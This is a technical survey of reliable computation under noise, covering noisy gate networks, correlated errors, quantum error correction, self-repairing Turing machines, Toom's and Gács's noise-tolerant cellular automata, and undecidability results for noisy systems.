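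Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for "almost all" functions of bits, noise increases the number of gates by at most a constant factor. But a logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some functions, such as parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had published a proof of this, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found two questionable steps in it and gave a new proof.

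The proof treats part of each gate's error as if it happened on the gate's input wires. If each wire fails with probability δ and an input bit arrives on m wires, all m copies are wrong with probability δᵐ. A single misread bit reverses the parity, so with n input bits, δᵐ can be at most about 1/n. For δ = 0.1, this takes about six wires per bit for a million inputs and about twelve for a trillion.

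### How much noise gates can tolerate

Information theory explains why a reliable circuit needs redundancy. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) shows that if a gate flips its output bit with probability ε, regardless of the correct value, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information about an input survives the gate. For ε = 0.01, at most about 96% survives one gate, and less than 2% survives a chain of 100 gates.

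A circuit can make up for the loss by sending the signal along several paths. As Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains, the information that arrives is at most the sum of what could arrive along each path. If every gate has k inputs, a circuit d gates deep has room for at most kᵈ paths of that length. With n input bits, at least one of them has no more than kᵈ/n of these paths, so the output carries at most about

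(k(1 − 2ε)²)ᵈ/n

bits of information about it. If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, this never exceeds 1/n, and no circuit can reliably compute a function that depends on a large number of inputs. For gates with three inputs, this happens when ε is about 0.211 or more. If k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, noise still forces the circuit to be deeper. For three-input gates with ε = 0.1, the number of inputs that a circuit can handle grows at most 1.92-fold per level instead of threefold, so a circuit with many inputs has to be about 1.7 times as deep.

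Exact thresholds are known for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that the threshold for three-input gates is 1/6. No other three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority vote when ε is 1/6 or more, so von Neumann's limit for voters applies to every formula built from three-input gates. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) extended the result to any odd number of inputs. The slope argument also gives these thresholds. A perfect vote among five has a slope of 1.875 at p = 1/2, so the threshold is ½(1 − 1/1.875), or about 0.233. With seven inputs, it is about 0.271.

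The threshold for two-input gates is only about 0.089, and *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) reports a conjecture that the same value holds for circuits in general. The threshold for general circuits of three-input gates is between 1/6 and 0.211, by the results above.

Hajek and Weller's construction works for ε up to 1/6 only if every gate fails with probability exactly ε. They call such gates "reliably unreliable". If some gates may fail less often, the methods they cite work only up to about 0.084. Real components don't have exact failure rates, so the lower limit is more relevant.

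### What correlated errors do

Correlated errors matter more than the exact threshold. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time but errors always occur in two copies at once, a perfect majority voter gives the wrong output 1.5% of the time, more often than a single copy.

A shared cause of failure limits what redundancy can achieve. Suppose that each copy errs with a probability of 0.01, and that a tenth of these errors have a cause that affects all copies at once, such as a drop in voltage. The shared failure then has a probability of 0.001, so a vote among three copies is wrong with a probability of about 0.0012 instead of 0.0003. With more copies, the error approaches 0.001 but cannot fall below it. A bug in a program is an extreme case, because all copies of the program have it.

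Correlations can also arise inside the machine. If a voter's output splits into three wires, all three carry any error it makes. If these three wires fed the next voter, it could not correct that error. Von Neumann's restoring stages therefore shuffle the wires of each bundle. He warned that without this shuffling, mistakes can accumulate and persist in a network with feedback.

The proofs can allow some dependence between errors. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) requires only that any given set of k possible faults all occur with probability at most εᵏ. Neighbouring faults may influence each other, but large groups of simultaneous faults must be extremely rare. A power failure breaks this condition. Suppose a million parts have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together in any step. For ε = 0.01, the condition would allow a probability of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If those parts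 are the whole memory, the machine loses its data after about a billion steps on average, whatever encoding it uses.

### Repairing every part at once

Stored information decays even when the machine isn't using it. Gács (2008) points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that running two computers and comparing them from time to time does not help, because both will probably have developed faults between comparisons. Each part of the machine needs its own means of correction.

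For example, if each of a million stored bits flips with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, one new error appears per step on average. A single processor that repairs one bit per step can barely keep up, and it falls behind if the memory doubles. If every small group of bits has its own repair circuit, repair can keep up regardless of the memory's size. Gács also requires faults to be transient, meaning they change the state of a part but not the rule it follows. If gates broke permanently, a network would eventually run out of working ones.

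### Getting rid of entropy

Error correction also has to discard information. A majority vote over three copies of a bit maps eight inputs to two outputs, erasing the record of which copy was wrong. A reversible machine cannot erase anything, so it can correct an error only by moving the record of it onto blank bits. Those bits then hold random data, and the next correction needs new blank ones.

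In 1996, Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or, Russell Impagliazzo and Noam Nisan showed that a noisy reversible circuit that receives no fresh zeros must be exponentially large in the number of steps it has to run. A reversible step leaves the total entropy of the bits unchanged, while noise that flips each bit with probability ε raises it. The number of bits minus their entropy measures how much information the circuit can still hold, and the noise multiplies this quantity by at most (1 − 2ε)² per step. With a million bits and ε = 0.01, less than one bit remains after about 340 steps, and doubling the number of bits adds only about 17 steps. A circuit that receives fresh zeros at every step avoids this limit.

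In practice, supplying fresh bits requires cooling. Gács notes that each cell of a fault-tolerant machine steadily gives off heat, which must be removed. A solid three-dimensional block of such cells therefore cannot be arbitrarily large. Doubling its side length gives eight times as many cells but only four times the surface area, so twice as much heat must pass through each square centimetre of the surface.

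### Quantum computers

Quantum computers have a threshold too. Aharonov and Ben-Or, and independently Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek, proved that a quantum computer can run for as long as desired if each operation fails with a probability below some fixed value. The machine spreads one logical quantum bit, or qubit, over many physical ones and measures only relations between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. These measurements reveal errors without revealing the stored information. A majority vote would require reading the qubits themselves, which destroys the quantum state.

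The early proofs use repeated encoding of qubits, in which each level of code protects the one above. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the physical error rate is 0.1%, and each level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. The error rate then falls to 10⁻⁴ after one level, 10⁻⁶ after two and 10⁻¹⁰ after three.

Google's quantum researchers reported in Nature in 2025 that a stored qubit became more reliable as they used more physical qubits to protect it. They arranged the qubits that hold the data in a square grid. Each time the side of the grid grew by two qubits, from three to five to seven, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1, reaching 0.143% per correction cycle with the largest grid. If this trend continued, reducing the rate to one error per million cycles would take a grid with a side of 27, or about 1,460 qubits including those used for measurements. The team also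 tested longer codes that correct only one type of error. Rare bursts of correlated errors, about one per hour, limited how well these codes worked.

Such experiments rely on ordinary computers to decide which corrections to make. In *A local automaton for the 2D toric code*, Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake (2024) warn that sending all measurements to a central computer could cause delays in large machines. They designed a memory for a flat grid of qubits in which every correction depends only on nearby measurements, and proved that it preserves a qubit for a time that grows exponentially with the memory's size. The measurements also serve as cooling, which the memory needs because reversible operations alone could not preserve the qubit.

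### A Turing machine that repairs itself

In the noisy Turing machines of Asarin and Collins, whose acceptance probabilities are computable, noise affects the whole tape at every step, and a single head cannot repair it all. Çapuni and Gács assume instead that noise affects only the head's actions and does not change symbols away from the head. At each step, there is a small probability that the head writes the wrong symbol, enters the wrong state or moves the wrong way. Under these conditions, they constructed a universal Turing machine that can carry out arbitrarily long computations at a constant noise level.

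A few faults in a row can leave the head in the middle of a stretch of tape that it has filled with wrong symbols, so storing three copies of every symbol would not be enough. The machine therefore divides its tape into blocks called colonies, each representing one cell of a second, simulated Turing machine. To simulate one step of the second machine, the head decodes the symbols in two neighbouring colonies, does the main computations three times, and changes the stored information only by a final majority vote. Every cell also contains its address in the colony and the number of the last step completed. The head makes frequent short zigzags to compare these entries, which reveals damage before the head has moved far in the wrong direction.

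This corrects short, isolated bursts of faults, but longer bursts can destroy several colonies. The second machine therefore runs the same program as the first, so its cells form colonies that represent the cells of a third machine, and so on. The lower level rebuilds the structure of damaged colonies, and the higher levels restore the information that was in them.

Faults too severe for the levels below level k occur near a given place and time with probability less than ε times 2 to the power −1.5ᵏ⁻¹. The power of 2 is below 10⁻¹¹ at level 10 and below 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ at level 20. If a computation does not finish within a certain number of steps, the machine moves it up to the next level, where errors are rarer. Faults cannot change the program, because it is part of the machine's fixed table of instructions.

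The user has to encode the input, with more redundancy for longer inputs. If a perfect machine writes its answer after t steps, then at any time after

t(log t)^(c log log t)

steps, where c is a constant, the output cell of the noisy machine contains the same answer with a probability of at least 1 minus a constant times ε. The slowdown grows more slowly than any power of t.

Noise therefore does not always destroy universality or remove undecidability. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the noisy machine's output cell will eventually contain a 1 with high probability. If one could, a program could run it on its own code and print the opposite of the predicted symbol, as in Turing's proof. The noisy machine would very probably print that opposite symbol too, contradicting the prediction.

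This result is compatible with the theorems of Braverman and colleagues, which apply to systems that can hold only limited information. The machine of Çapuni and Gács has an endless tape and uses more levels of protection the longer it runs. On a finite tape, it would run out of levels, and a large enough burst of faults would eventually destroy the computation. The result also depends on the tape keeping its symbols while the head is elsewhere. If the symbols decay everywhere, a universal machine needs a processor in every cell, as in the cellular automata that Gács designed.

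## Cellular automata that remember their past despite noise

A cellular automaton has a processor in every cell, so it can repair its whole memory in parallel. But all its cells follow the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on a few nearby cells. The automaton has no reliable supervisor and none of the long, shuffled wires in von Neumann's networks. For a long time it was unclear whether such an automaton could keep even one bit if every cell sometimes errs.

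A noisy automaton forgets its past if its statistics converge to the same invariant measure from every starting configuration. Mathematicians call such an automaton ergodic, which is a different use of the word from "ergodic measure". If noise can put any symbol in any cell, every finite automaton eventually forgets, as a finite Ising magnet does, so only an infinite grid can remember forever. In the known examples that do, a finite piece of the grid keeps a stored bit for a time that grows exponentially with the piece's size.

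If a noisy automaton forgets its past, its long-run statistics can be computed. Marcovici, Sablik and Taati (2019), in *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise*, proved that a program can compute the automaton's invariant measure when there is only one and the error probabilities are computable. Like the search method of Galatolo and colleagues, the program narrows down the candidate measures, here using larger and larger windows of cells. An automaton that computes reliably must remember its past, because otherwise its distant future would not depend on its input.

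### Why a simple vote fails

Suppose each cell in an endless row takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, and then errs with a small probability. If the row starts with all 0s, noise will eventually create a block of ten 1s somewhere. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, explains that the vote does little to remove this block because neighbouring cells within it agree with each other. Noise moves the two ends of the block at random, so its length follows a random walk. The length eventually returns to zero, but the average time this takes is infinite, and other blocks appear in the meantime.

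In a two-dimensional grid, a natural rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. This rule leaves a square island of 1s unchanged, because each corner cell and two of its neighbours are 1s, which makes three votes out of five. In simulations, unbiased noise wears down the corners, and an island n cells wide disappears after about n² steps. If the noise favours 1s, however, large islands grow, because the noise pushes the boundary outwards at a constant speed while the vote pushes it inwards at a speed of only about 1/n.

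### Toom's rule

In the 1970s, Andrei Toom found rules that remove islands at a constant speed. In the best known of them, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Without noise, a 3 × 3 island of 1s disappears in five steps:

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
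| 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

At first, only the north-east corner cell has 0s both to the north and to the east, so it alone changes. This exposes the two cells on the next diagonal, and so on. A 0 just outside the western or southern edge has only one relevant neighbour in the island, so the island cannot spread there. An n × n square disappears after 2n − 1 steps.

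Other shapes also disappear, because any finite island fits into a right triangle whose long side faces north-east. Each step removes the outermost diagonal of the triangle. Weak noise slows this down but cannot stop it, even if every error produces a 1. In one of Gács's simulations, an island of 1s shrank although 4% of the cells erred at each step, always towards 1. The rule treats 0s and 1s alike, so it removes islands of 0s in the same way. A grid that starts with all 0s or all 1s therefore keeps its starting value in most cells forever.

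Gács reports that simulations suggest the rule works for error probabilities up to about 0.06. The existing proofs give no explicit bound, and the one that can be derived from them is much lower.

### A geometric test for voting rules

Toom also found a test for all two-state rules that are monotone, meaning that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. A group of neighbours is decisive for 0 if the result is 0 whenever they are all 0. Without noise, the rule removes every finite island of 1s exactly when the smallest convex shapes around each decisive group have no point common to all of them. Toom proved that a rule that passes this test also keeps the all-0 state stable under weak noise.

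Under Toom's rule, any two of the three cells are decisive. The shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common, so the rule passes the test. In the vote among five cells, any three are decisive, and every shape contains the central cell, so that rule fails.

The test also shows that no monotone two-state rule in one dimension can remove both kinds of island. In one dimension the shapes are intervals, and if the intervals for 0 have no common point, two of them must be separated by a gap. Any group decisive for 1 must share a cell with both of the corresponding groups, since otherwise the neighbours could force the results 0 and 1 at the same time. Every interval for 1 therefore covers the gap, so the rule fails to remove some islands of 0s.

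### Memories found by machine learning

Two dimensions allow many memories besides Toom's. A memory is robust if the majority value lasts longer and longer as the grid grows, for a whole range of noise strengths and biases. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied rules that update each cell by a vote among some of the cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. They proved that if all cells update together, such a rule gives a robust memory exactly when the pattern of voting cells changes under a half turn.

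One of their examples takes a vote among the northern, north-eastern, eastern, southern and western neighbours. In simulations where cells update at random times, it tolerates unbiased noise of up to about 26%, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule. These figures give the probability that noise chooses a cell's value at random, so half of the affected cells still get the right value. If the noise always chooses the same value, the limit for the new rule is only about 4%.

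There are 2⁵¹² two-state rules that depend on a 3 × 3 block, and a random one is almost never a memory. Pajouheshgar and colleagues therefore represented the rule as a small neural network, trained it to erase large islands despite noise, and then converted it into an ordinary two-state rule. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, none of which was a majority vote. All cells updated together during training, but all 37 rules also worked when cells updated at random times.

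Three of the rules examined closely still worked after many random changes. It took about 50 changes among the 512 entries of a rule's table before half of the altered rules failed. This test was less demanding than the original one because it checked only whether a rule could still shrink both kinds of island without noise.

### Stacking copies to build a computer

In 1988, Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to protect an arbitrary computation rather than just one stored bit. They start with a one-dimensional automaton, which can be universal, and replace each of its cells with a plane of copies. At each step, the cells first apply Toom's rule within each plane, which corrects most errors. They then apply the original rule along each line perpendicular to the planes, which advances the computation.

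Miękisz and Taati (2025), in *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions*, state the guarantee that for every δ > 0 there is a noise level ε > 0 at which each cell, at any time, differs from the error-free computation with probability at most δ. Errors may depend on each other within the same limits as for the self-repairing Turing machine.

If a computation uses S cells for T steps, a finite square of copies with a side proportional to log(ST) can replace each infinite plane. For a million cells and a billion steps, log₂(ST) is about 50, so around 2,500 copies of each symbol are enough, up to a constant factor.

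The construction needs three dimensions, so the difficulty of removing heat limits its physical size. Gács also considers it unrealistic to require all cells of a very large array to update simultaneously. He later designed a two-dimensional computer that uses only a constant factor more space than the original computation and a logarithmic factor more time, but its cells need a much more elaborate organisation.

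### The positive rates conjecture

Many researchers believed that no such design was possible in one dimension. According to the positive rates conjecture, every one-dimensional automaton forgets its past if each symbol always has a positive probability of appearing in each cell.

One reason was that the one-dimensional Ising model and similar systems in thermal equilibrium have no phase transitions, so a row of spins cannot stay magnetised. There was also direct evidence for simple rules. Gray (1982) proved in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems on Z* that a row of two-state cells has only one invariant measure if neighbours always encourage agreement or always encourage disagreement.

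A third reason is that the states of nearby cells do not show which cells are in error. At the left end of a long block of 1s among 0s, a cell has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, whether the 0s or the 1s are the errors. The cell therefore has no information about which way the boundary should move. In two dimensions, the shape of an island provides this information.

In 1978, Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published a rule that, without noise, removes all finite islands from a row. But the rule is not monotone, so Toom's theorem does not guarantee that it withstands noise. Kihong Park showed in 1996 that it loses its memory of the past under strongly biased noise.

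### How Gács refuted the conjecture

If the cells near a boundary cannot determine which side is wrong, the information has to come from some larger organisation. Kurdyumov outlined such a design in 1978. Gács gave a complete construction in 1986 for cells that update together, and published a version in 2001 for cells that update at random times. Both constructions refute the conjecture. According to the Japanese overview *Gacs' Cellular Automata*, the 2001 paper is more than 200 pages long and appeared with a 40-page guide by its referee, Lawrence Gray.

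Gray's guide describes a simplified automaton with the same kind of hierarchy of colonies as the self-repairing Turing machine, except that each colony simulates one cell of a second automaton. Each cell's state has six fields: its address, its age (the colony's progress through the current round of work), one bit of the simulated cell's state, a mailbox, a workspace and some flags. In each round, a colony collects information from neighbouring colonies, computes the simulated cell's next state and stores it.

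Addresses and ages make small damage easy to find. If the addresses of three neighbouring cells are 4, 17 and 6, the middle one must be wrong. The rule destroys cells that do not fit, and their neighbours rebuild them.

A simulated cell goes wrong only if two separate bursts of errors hit the same part of the row within a short time, so its error probability is roughly proportional to ε². Suppose a round involves a million cell updates, any two of which may cause a failure. That gives about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If ε = 10⁻¹⁵, a simulated cell fails with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the next level is more reliable still. But if ε = 10⁻¹¹, the failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is higher than the original error rate, so the hierarchy does not help.

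The automaton tolerates only very low noise because a colony must be large enough to store and process the entire state of a simulated cell. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) describes the permitted error rate as extremely small. Taati writes in the slides for a 2021 talk, *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything!*, that the automaton needs an "astronomical number of symbols".

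The hardest errors to handle are long bursts that look like valid colonies. The lowest level cannot detect them, because all their addresses and ages fit together. Gács's rule therefore accepts any locally consistent structure. A colony with wrong contents amounts to a wrong cell in the second automaton, which the next level can correct. The rule also erases pieces of incomplete colonies, which makes room for new ones.

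The 2001 automaton can start with every cell in the same state and build up the hierarchy as it runs. The construction can also preserve an infinite sequence of bits. Gács finds it surprising that in one dimension, preserving a single bit seems to require all the organisation needed for general computation. In 2023 he wrote that people were still looking for a simpler example.

### The simplest one-dimensional systems

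Gács's automaton does not settle the conjecture for very simple rules. *Ergodicity Criterion for One-Sided, One-Dimensional IPS with a Long-Lived State* (2025) restates it for systems in which each update depends only on a cell and its right neighbour. Such systems seem too simple to remember anything, but proving that they forget is difficult when the noise is weak. For two-state rules that depend on two cells and treat left and right alike, three probabilities define the rule. Marcovici and colleagues note that standard methods prove forgetting for more than 90% of the possible combinations, but fail for some in which the rule is almost deterministic.

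*Ergodicity without monotonicity* (Głuchowski and Menz, November 2026) proved a new part of the conjecture for the East model, a simplified model of glass in which each cell is either vacant or occupied. At random times, a cell whose right neighbour is vacant gets a new value, which is "occupied" with probability p. A long occupied block therefore stays frozen until a vacancy reaches it from the right. Noise occasionally gives any cell a new value regardless of its neighbour, and this value is "occupied" with probability s.

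Głuchowski and Menz proved that the noisy model forgets its past whenever s is at least p. They trace the present state back to the earlier cells that influenced it. In systems that are not monotone, some of these influences are positive and others negative, which normally prevents a simple comparison. They average over some of the random events to make all the contributions positive, and show that noise makes the influence of the distant past die out. The conjecture for simple two-state systems remains open only when s is less than p. In that case, noise creates vacancies more often than ordinary updates do, which should help the system forget, but the averaged contributions can be negative.

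### Rules that forget quickly

Strong enough noise makes any cellular automaton lose all information about its starting configuration. Suppose each cell's next state depends on three cells, and noise replaces that state with a random symbol with probability ε. We can trace a cell's state back to three earlier cells, then to the cells that influenced those, and so on. A branch ends wherever noise replaced the state. If ε is greater than 2/3, each cell leads back to fewer than one earlier cell on average, so all the branches eventually end and the starting configuration has no influence.

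Many automata also forget under very weak noise. Marcovici and colleagues proved this for several classes, each under suitable types of noise. These classes include rules under which one symbol spreads, as the 0s did in an earlier example, and rules whose moving particles destroy each other when they collide. They also include surjective rules, under which every configuration has a predecessor. All reversible rules are surjective.

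Taati showed that in a noisy reversible automaton, a region of n cells loses all trace of its starting state in a number of steps proportional to log n. Reversible circuits without fresh zeros lose information at a similar rate. In an infinite automaton, however, information can also enter a region from outside, so the proof has to show that noise destroys information faster than it can flow in.

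We can see why from the quantity used earlier for reversible circuits, the gap between the number of bits and their entropy. Take a reversible two-state rule under which each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours. The rule cannot create a gap from nothing, so the gap in a window of n cells is at most the gap that a window of n + 2 cells had one step earlier. Noise that flips each cell with probability ε then multiplies the gap by at most (1 − 2ε)², as in a circuit. Tracing this back to the start gives a bound after t steps of

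(n + 2t)(1 − 2ε)²ᵗ

bits. The first factor grows because the window can receive information from a wider and wider area, but the second shrinks exponentially. For ε = 0.01, a window of 1,000 cells is within 0.01 of complete randomness after about 390 steps, in the sense that no event's probability differs by more than that. A window of a million cells takes only about 155 steps more.

Marcovici and Taati (2026), in *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful*, extended this result beyond reversible rules. A Bernoulli measure is a distribution in which all cells are independent and have the same probabilities. If a noisy automaton of any dimension has an invariant Bernoulli measure, and every symbol always has a positive chance of appearing, then the automaton forgets exponentially fast. The time a region takes to forget grows at most logarithmically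 with its width. The proof measures the distance from the Bernoulli measure by relative entropy, which generalises the gap above. A similar theorem holds for cells that update at random times, but its proof is longer because there is no strict limit on how far information can travel in a given time.

Every automaton that remembers its past despite such noise must therefore have correlated cells in all its steady states. It must also be irreversible, at least when the noise adds a random value to each cell. Toom's rule is irreversible because its majority votes erase the record of the errors.

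### Memories that need noise

An automaton that remembers at one noise level need not remember at lower levels. The one-dimensional automaton of Marsan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, remembers at one noise level but forgets when the noise is very low or close to 1.

The automaton has two layers. The first is Gács's automaton. In the second, each cell has a counter that cycles from 0 to k − 1 and forces an error in the first layer whenever it reaches 0. If the counters are out of step, these errors are scattered, and Gács's automaton can repair them. The second layer also contains arrows that move to the right and synchronise the counters they pass. Noise both creates and destroys these arrows.

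At the higher noise level, errors keep the counters out of step, so the first layer retains its information. At very low noise, the arrows survive long enough to synchronise stretches of more than k cells. All the cells in such a stretch then lose their contents at the same moment, once every k steps. Information can move only one cell per step, so it cannot cross the stretch between two erasures. Eventually these barriers cut off the present from the starting configuration. (The paper's introduction once prints "ergodic" where it should say that the earlier examples are non-ergodic at low noise.)

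The proof uses enormous counters. It sets the higher noise level to 1/ln ln ln k, so even a level of 0.5 would require k to be about 10⁷⁰³. Gács's automaton tolerates only far weaker noise, which requires a far larger k.

Pajouheshgar and colleagues found a much simpler two-dimensional rule that also needs noise, although their evidence comes from simulations. Each cell is either +1 or −1. Without noise, small islands of −1s among +1s can last forever. Under unbiased noise, such islands accumulate and merge until −1 dominates, whatever the starting state. But moderate noise that slightly favours +1 makes the islands unstable, and the grid then keeps whichever majority it started with.

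## Undecidable questions about noisy systems of unlimited size

The three-dimensional automaton that Gács and Reif built from Toom's rule can run any program despite noise, so some questions about its distant future are undecidable. For example, it could run a given program and write a 1 in an output cell if the program halts. With weak enough noise, a copy of that cell holds a 1 in the long run with probability at least 0.99 if the program halts, and at most 0.01 if it runs forever. So no algorithm can estimate this probability to within 0.1 for every program.

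This does not contradict Theorem A of Braverman and colleagues, under which noise makes all ergodic measures computable at almost every noise level. Its proof relies on a property that noise on an infinite grid of cells does not have.

### Where the computability proof fails

Theorem A requires a compact space, and the configurations of an infinite grid form one if two configurations count as close when they agree on a large window around the centre. The proof also uses the fact that noise can carry any two sufficiently close states to the same place, which limits the number of ergodic measures to finitely many.

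This step fails when noise acts independently on each cell. Suppose one grid contains only 0s, and another contains 0s in a central window of a million cells and 1s everywhere else. The two grids are close in the above sense. If the rule leaves every cell unchanged and noise flips each cell with probability 0.01, then one step later 1% of the first grid's cells are 1s, compared with 99% of the second's. A configuration cannot have both proportions of 1s, so the noise cannot turn the two grids into the same configuration.

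With finitely many cells, some overlap always remains. Suppose two rows start with opposite values in every cell, and each cell flips with probability 0.01. Even if we coordinate their noise as well as possible, the probability that the rows are identical after one step is 2% for one cell, 0.06% for three cells, about 2 × 10⁻⁷³ for 101 cells, and zero only for an infinite row.

The search for separate regions would therefore give a wrong answer on an infinite grid. Under weak noise, Toom's rule has at least two ergodic measures, one with mostly 0s and one with mostly 1s. The search would indicate only one, because independent noise can turn any pattern in a finite window into any other in one step, so all the patches would form a single cluster. Both measures give every finite pattern a positive probability, and only averages over the whole grid tell them apart with certainty.

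### The claim about infinite-dimensional systems

Braverman and colleagues state in their 2015 letter that the theorem also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, because noise leaves only finitely many "well separated" ergodic measures. This is not true when the noise acts independently on each cell. One counterexample is an infinite stack of planes, each following Toom's rule independently of the others. Under weak noise, each plane keeps its own majority, so every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s gives a different ergodic measure. One of these measures has a majority of 1s in plane n exactly when program n halts. No program can compute this measure, because its probability of a 1 in plane n could be used to determine whether program n halts.

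In this example, the starting configuration has to contain the answers. The automaton of Gács and Reif can also find them itself, by running all programs in parallel and recording which ones have halted. Even a computable starting configuration can then lead to long-run statistics that no program can compute.

The letter's claim does hold for some noise that acts on the whole grid at once. Suppose that at each step, noise has a 0.001 probability of replacing the entire configuration with random symbols. As in the three-state example, these replacements erase the effect of the starting configuration, so the system has only one invariant measure and a program can compute it.

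The letter's space-bounded Church–Turing thesis is compatible with undecidability on infinite grids. A cell with a 1% chance of flipping its value at each step can pass on about 0.92 bits per step. An infinite grid of such cells can carry infinitely many bits, so the thesis sets no limit on what it can compute.

### Computing a steady state without knowing that it is unique

A program can compute a noisy automaton's invariant measure when there is only one, yet it can be undecidable whether there is only one.

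Suppose we want to know the probability of a 1 in a given cell to within 0.01. The search for the invariant measure stops once all the remaining candidates agree on this probability to within 0.01. We do not have to prove that there is only one invariant measure. If there are two, and they give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for a 1 in that cell, the search runs forever.

To establish uniqueness, the search would have to succeed for every accuracy and every window of cells. If it succeeds at an accuracy of 0.01, two measures may still differ by 0.001, or only in the patterns of very large windows. A search that has run for a year without success may still succeed the next day. Uniqueness is therefore a Π₂ statement: for every accuracy and every window, there is a stage at which the search succeeds.

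A question of this form can be decidable. Under strong enough noise, for example, the answer is always yes. A proof of undecidability has to show that an algorithm for answering the question would also solve the halting problem.

### Early proofs that forgetting is undecidable

The earliest such proofs concern systems in which some changes never happen. Marcovici and colleagues note that a deterministic automaton, which has no noise, loses all trace of its starting configuration only if it is nilpotent. A nilpotent automaton turns every starting configuration into the same uniform one after some fixed number of steps.

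Jarkko Kari proved in 1992 that nilpotency is undecidable even for a single row of cells. His proof uses square tiles with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. For any Turing machine, one can design a set of tiles that covers the infinite plane if and only if the machine runs forever, because the tiling has to contain records of longer and longer runs. Each cell of Kari's automaton takes the tile that fits next to those of its neighbours, or becomes a blank that spreads if none fits. Every starting row therefore becomes entirely blank if and only if the tiles cannot cover the plane, which is the case when the machine halts.

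*Probabilistic cellular automata, invariant measures, and perfect sampling* (2010) used the deterministic case to give a new proof that it is undecidable whether an automaton with random updates forgets its initial state. The original proof derives from a method Kurdyumov (1978) introduced in *An algorithm-theoretic method of studying homogeneous random media*. In *Algorithmical Unsolvability of the Ergodicity Problem for Locally Interacting Processes*, Toom (2000) extended the result to rows of cells that change one at a time at random moments. For each Turing machine, he constructed a system that forgets its initial state if and only if the machine halts.

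Every rate in Toom's systems is 0 or 1, so a cell can never make a change that the rule forbids. If noise can put any symbol in any cell, an automaton must correct errors to remember anything, and very few known automata can do this. The proof must also show that the automaton forgets every possible start when the machine halts, including starts that look as if the computation had gone differently.

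### Noisy tilings

A tiling can contain a computation without changing over time, because successive rows can record successive steps. Gayral asked whether such patterns withstand noise in *The Besicovitch-Stability of Noisy Tilings is Undecidable* (2021). In his model, noise obscures each cell independently with probability ε, and the matching rules do not apply to obscured cells. A set of tiles is stable if every typical noisy tiling agrees with some perfect tiling except on a share of cells that goes to zero as ε does.

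For each Turing machine, Gayral built a set of tiles that is stable if and only if the machine never halts on a blank tape. He started from a set Raphael Robinson designed in 1971, whose tiles must form squares within larger squares at every scale. Some of the squares contain a record of the machine's run, and a square 4ⁿ + 1 tiles wide has room for 2ⁿ + 1 steps. When a record reaches the halting state, a signal travels to the edge of the square and allows the lines outside it to be either blue or green.

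In a typical perfect tiling, all the structures of this size must have the same colour. In a noisy tiling, obscured cells can hide the places where blue and green clash, so half of the structures can be blue and half green. However small ε is, such a tiling differs from every typical perfect one in at least a fraction

1/(8 × 16ⁿ)

of its cells, where 2ⁿ + 1 steps are enough for the machine to halt. If the machine never halts, the choice of colour never arises, and the differences disappear as ε goes to zero.

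This instability can be very hard to see. For a machine that halts after 1,000 steps, n is 10 and the guaranteed difference is about one cell in 9 × 10¹². The question concerns the limit as noise vanishes, as does the stability of automata that Marsan and Sablik studied. Gayral and Sablik had already found an algorithm that decides whether a set of tiles is stable in one dimension.

### A memory that depends on the halting problem

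In *Undecidable quantum storage*, Seth Douglas and Nidhal Mghirbi (November 2026) showed that undecidability can also occur at fixed, positive noise rates. They built quantum circuits in which every site of a grid repeats the same schedule of local operations. After every operation, noise of rate ε replaces qubits, including those that control the error correction, with completely random ones. The circuit is fixed, and only the noise rate varies.

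For each circuit, a program can list separate intervals of noise rates, called windows. Window n belongs to input n of a universal Turing machine:

- If the machine runs forever on input n, the circuit can store a qubit for a time that grows without limit as the grid gets larger.
- If the machine halts on input n, the circuit loses the qubit after a time that does not depend on the size of the grid.

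Fidelity measures how well the qubit is preserved, and is 1 if the qubit comes back intact. Measuring the qubit and keeping only an ordinary record of the result can give a fidelity of 1/2. In a storing window, the fidelity stays at or above 15/16 for the guaranteed time. In a forgetting window, it eventually falls arbitrarily close to 1/2, however the user encoded the qubit.

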